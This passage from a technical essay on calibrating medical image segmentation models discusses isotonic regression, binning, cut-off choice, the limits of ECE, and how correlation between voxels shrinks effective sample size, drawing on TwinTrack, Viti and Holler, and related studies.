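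- PAV finds the nearest non-decreasing sequence, and this operation never moves two sequences further apart. The root-mean-square gap between the two maps is therefore at most the average root-mean-square change that PAV makes to each expert's rates.

The last bound averages over all 250 bins, so the gap could be larger in the few bins that contain tumour. But such a gap would occur only if several experts marked high-scored voxels much less often than lower-scored ones.

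A fit to a single expert could plausibly do badly if that expert drew unusually large or small tumours. The average of five fits should not have this problem, but its Dice is almost as low and its ECE is the same to four decimal places. Kirscher and colleagues state that the methods differ only in the calibration target, and they don't explain the gap. Perhaps the per-expert maps were fitted on individual voxels, without the 250 bins, or the comparison contains an error. Inspecting the fitted maps would probably settle the question. Until then, I would not treat the 0.30 as evidence that the mean human response is a much better target. I trust the comparison with the uncalibrated model more, and it shows a small gain.

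### Choosing a new cut-off

Rousseau, Becker and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Post hoc calibration of medical segmentation models*, that calibration can damage masks. They compared several methods on brain tumours, stroke lesions and a collection of tasks with several expert annotations per image. On average, isotonic regression lowered the ECE by 66% but also lowered the Dice score by 10.9%, while retraining the network's last layer lowered the ECE by 67.6% and the Dice by only 3.5%. One task pulled the Dice averages down, so the typical loss was probably smaller.

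Part of the loss may come from keeping the cut-off at 0.5. Suppose a mask has a Dice score of $D$. Adding a voxel that is tumour with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score when

$$p > \frac{D}{2}.$$

If the Dice is 0.6, the best mask includes every voxel with a true probability above 0.3. A network trained with a Dice loss learns to give such voxels high scores, so a cut-off of 0.5 works well on its raw output. If calibration then changes those scores to calibrated probabilities of 0.35, the same cut-off removes voxels that should stay in the mask.

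The remedy is to apply the calibration map to the cut-off too. If isotonic regression maps a raw score of 0.5 to 0.35, a cut-off of 0.35 reproduces the original mask, apart from ties. Lemay and colleagues searched for the best cut-off for each of their models on the multiple sclerosis data. The cut-off can't be moved this way for the challenge's thresholded Dice, which applies the same cut-offs to the prediction and to the experts' votes.

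Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, instead restrict the map so that it can't change which class ranks first at any voxel. They attribute the drop in Dice to small calibration sets and to the mismatch between the Dice loss used in training and the log loss used in calibration. Their restricted maps can't lower the Dice, and still calibrated well on medical and ordinary images. With two classes, however, a voxel with a raw score of 0.6 and a true probability of 0.35 must keep a value of at least 0.5, so its probability stays wrong.

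All these voxelwise maps also ignore position. A score of 0.3 gets the same correction at the edge of a tumour as deep inside healthy tissue, although calibration errors often concentrate near boundaries. *Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) describes Platt scaling as a convolution with a kernel one voxel wide, and tests wider kernels that also use neighbouring voxels. A kernel five voxels wide captured most of the benefit. Because these wider maps use the neighbours, they can reverse the order of two voxels' probabilities.

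### Why ECE barely moved

TwinTrack's reliability curve moved much closer to the diagonal, but the ECE fell only from 0.0156 to 0.0147. Kirscher and colleagues explain that most voxels are easy background with scores near zero, so the bin near zero dominates the ECE.

Suppose 99% of the voxels in a region have scores near zero, with a gap of 0.01 between the average score and the true frequency, perhaps because the model overlooks part of some tumours. The other 1% lie in or around the visible tumour and have a gap of 0.20. The ECE is

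$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.0119.$$

A calibration map that completely removes the error around the tumour moves the reliability diagram there from 20 points off the diagonal to exactly on it. The ECE falls by only 17%, from 0.0119 to 0.0099. If the gap in the background grew from 0.010 to 0.012 at the same time, the ECE would barely change.

A constant forecast of zero for every voxel has an ECE equal to the share of tumour voxels. If that share is 1%, the ECE is 0.01, which is lower than any value in TwinTrack's results table.

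#### A floor from disagreement

The challenge computes the ECE against each expert separately and averages the five results. A map that exactly matches the mean human response still has a positive ECE, because individual experts differ from that mean. In a bin where the experts mark 10%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 60% of voxels, a prediction of 30% is off by 16 percentage points on average.

This version of ECE also favours the median of the five rates over their mean, because the median has the smallest average absolute gap. A prediction of 20% in the same bin is off by only 14 points on average. The metric therefore penalises TwinTrack slightly for predicting the mean, as it is meant to. Comparing the output directly with the mean human response, as the reliability diagram does, would be fairer.

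#### Restricting the region

Leaving out most of the background keeps it from dominating the ECE. Popordanoska and colleagues count only voxels inside the brain. In the example with 99% background, suppose the analyst keeps 50,000 of a million voxels, including all 10,000 around the tumour. The ECE is then 0.048 before the correction and 0.008 after it, a fall of 83% instead of 17%. The ECE depends so strongly on the size of the region that readers can't compare ECEs from studies that use different regions.

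The analyst can safely choose the region by anatomy or by the model's own scores, but not by the experts' contours, because selecting voxels by label changes the frequency of tumour at each score. Suppose 1,000 voxels have a score of 0.1 and 100 of them are tumour, so the model is calibrated at that score. Keeping only voxels close to a contour may remove 600 of the healthy voxels and none of the tumour. The frequency among the remaining 400 is then 25%, and the model appears to be off by 15 points.

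The same caution applies to regions defined by expert agreement. *Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) reports on seven teams that segmented the pancreas, kidneys and liver on CT. It separates voxels on which three radiologists agree from those on which they don't, and calculates the Dice score only where they agree. The organisers found that the most accurate models were also the best calibrated. This doesn't show that better calibration caused better masks, because there were only seven teams and an accurate model gets a low ECE on easy background anyway. The radiologists also corrected the same automatic segmentation, which probably made them agree more than they would have independently.

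Another approach, *average calibration error*, gives every bin the same weight. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends it because uncertain predictions tend to lie at tissue boundaries, where they matter clinically. In the example, it falls from 0.105 to 0.005 once the error around the tumour is removed. However, a bin with ten voxels counts as much as a bin with a million, so noise in the sparse bins can dominate the result.

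### Forty scans or millions of voxels

Neighbouring voxels in a scan mostly share a label, so a calibration set of 40 scans with a million voxels each provides fewer than 40 million independent pieces of evidence, even though its label count is far above any threshold for using isotonic regression.

Kirscher and colleagues argue in *TwinTrack* that fitting isotonic regression directly to voxels would be computationally demanding and prone to overfitting, and that the 250 bins make the fit more stable. They chose 250 as a compromise between detail and stability on the calibration scans, but report no comparison with a voxel-level fit.

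A standard formula from survey statistics shows what correlation does to the sample size. Suppose a bin contains $m$ voxels from each of $N$ scans, and the labels of two voxels from the same scan have correlation $\rho$. The bin's mean label is then as accurate as the mean of

$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho} \approx \frac{N}{\rho}$$

independent labels, where the approximation holds for large $m$. With 40 scans and $\rho = 0.1$, this is 400 labels, however fine the voxels are. For a bin with a true frequency of 0.5, the standard error is 0.025. If the 160,000 voxels in the bin were independent, it would be 0.001.

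Binning averages out the noise of single voxels but doesn't increase the number of patients. In TwinTrack, if 1% of each region is tumour, one bin holds as many voxels as 16 average tumours. A few patients with large tumours could therefore determine the calibration map at high probabilities, with or without binning.

#### A guarantee for correlated pixels

Viti and Holler, by contrast, argue that treating each pixel as a data point greatly increases the effective size of the calibration set, and that useful guarantees are possible with as few as 50 images. They calibrate by histogram binning, using one set of images to choose the bin edges and another to estimate the label frequencies.

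They do not assume that pixels are independent. Their bound uses a number $R$ for each pixel, which adds up how strongly its label influences the labels of all later pixels in the same bin, with the pixel itself counting as 1. If every pixel has the same $R$ and labels are as variable as possible, then for small $\varepsilon$ the bound on a bin's error simplifies to about

$$\Pr\big(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\Big),$$

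where $n$ is the number of pixels in the bin. Correlation in effect divides the sample size by $R^2$. With $R = 1$, this is the usual bound for independent labels.

Fifty images of 256 × 256 pixels give about 328,000 pixels in each of ten bins. If $R$ is 30, the pixels in each bin count as 364 independent labels, and all ten bins are accurate to ±0.1 with a probability of at least 98%. If $R$ is 60, they count as 91 labels, and the bound gives no guarantee. So 50 images can be enough, but only if the dependence between pixels is limited.

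The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The images are independent of each other.
- Once the recalibrated value of a pixel is known, the values at other pixels carry no further information about its label.
- The frequency of positives at a given value is the same everywhere in the image.

Viti and Holler tested the assumption that other pixels can be ignored, using small neural networks that predict labels with and without the surrounding values. The surrounding values made little or no difference on photographs of pets, but they seemed to matter on ultrasound images of breast tumours, which are often small. Pancreatic tumours are small too, so the assumption is doubtful for TwinTrack's data.

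Nobody can compute $R$ exactly either. Viti and Holler estimate it by training a network on patches of labels, mostly 32 × 32 pixels, and fitting a curve in which the influence of one label on another fades to zero with distance, so the guarantee is also only an estimate. Such a curve can't represent an error that affects a whole scan, such as a type of tumour whose probability the model always underestimates. Popordanoska and colleagues found many scans in which the model erred in the same direction throughout, which suggests that such errors are common. If they are, only data from more patients will help, not more pixels from the same scans.

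#### Pixel-level isotonic regression in the same experiments

Viti and Holler also fitted isotonic regression directly to pixels, which Kirscher and colleagues warn against. They used nine data sets, four of them medical, each with 150 to 739 images split between calibration and testing. The fit took 3 to 21 seconds, so computing time was not an obstacle for two-dimensional images. On most data sets, isotonic regression performed about as well as beta calibration and logistic scaling, as measured by the share of pixels whose probability was close to the true frequency. This suggests that it did not overfit severely.

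Only histogram binning kept the largest error over all output values below 0.1 with a probability above 90%. This matches what Gupta and Ramdas found on credit card data, where the small blocks of the isotonic fit had large errors.

Binning achieved this accuracy but produced worse masks on some data sets. The table shows the relative change in Dice score on the medical images.

| Method | Thyroid nodules | Skin lesions | Bowel polyps | Breast tumours |
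|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | −0.55% | −0.19% | −0.75% | +8.31% |
| Logistic scaling | −0.02% | −0.41% | −0.07% | +4.21% |
| Binning, 10 bins | −3.43% | −0.33% | −9.11% | +2.56% |
| Binning, 30 bins | −14.2% | −0.49% | −0.87% | +3.84% |

The breast tumour set is the smallest, with 150 images, so its large gains are the least certain. Isotonic regression never lost more than 0.75% on any of the nine data sets. Equal-mass bins can do much worse because all the pixels in a bin fall on the same side of the cut-off. If lesions cover 4% of the pixels and there are ten bins, the top bin is at most 40% lesion. Its fitted value is below 0.5, so the mask is empty. PAV sets its block edges from the labels, so it can separate the lesion from its surroundings.

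These results don't settle the dispute for CT. The nine data sets contain two-dimensional images, most with objects larger than a pancreatic tumour, and neither paper compares voxel-level and binned isotonic fits on the same scans. It would be simple to compare the two on TwinTrack's 40 calibration scans by fitting both maps on some patients and scoring them on the others. The split has to be by patient, because a random split of voxels would put neighbouring voxels from the same tumour on both sides and make any overfitting hard to see.
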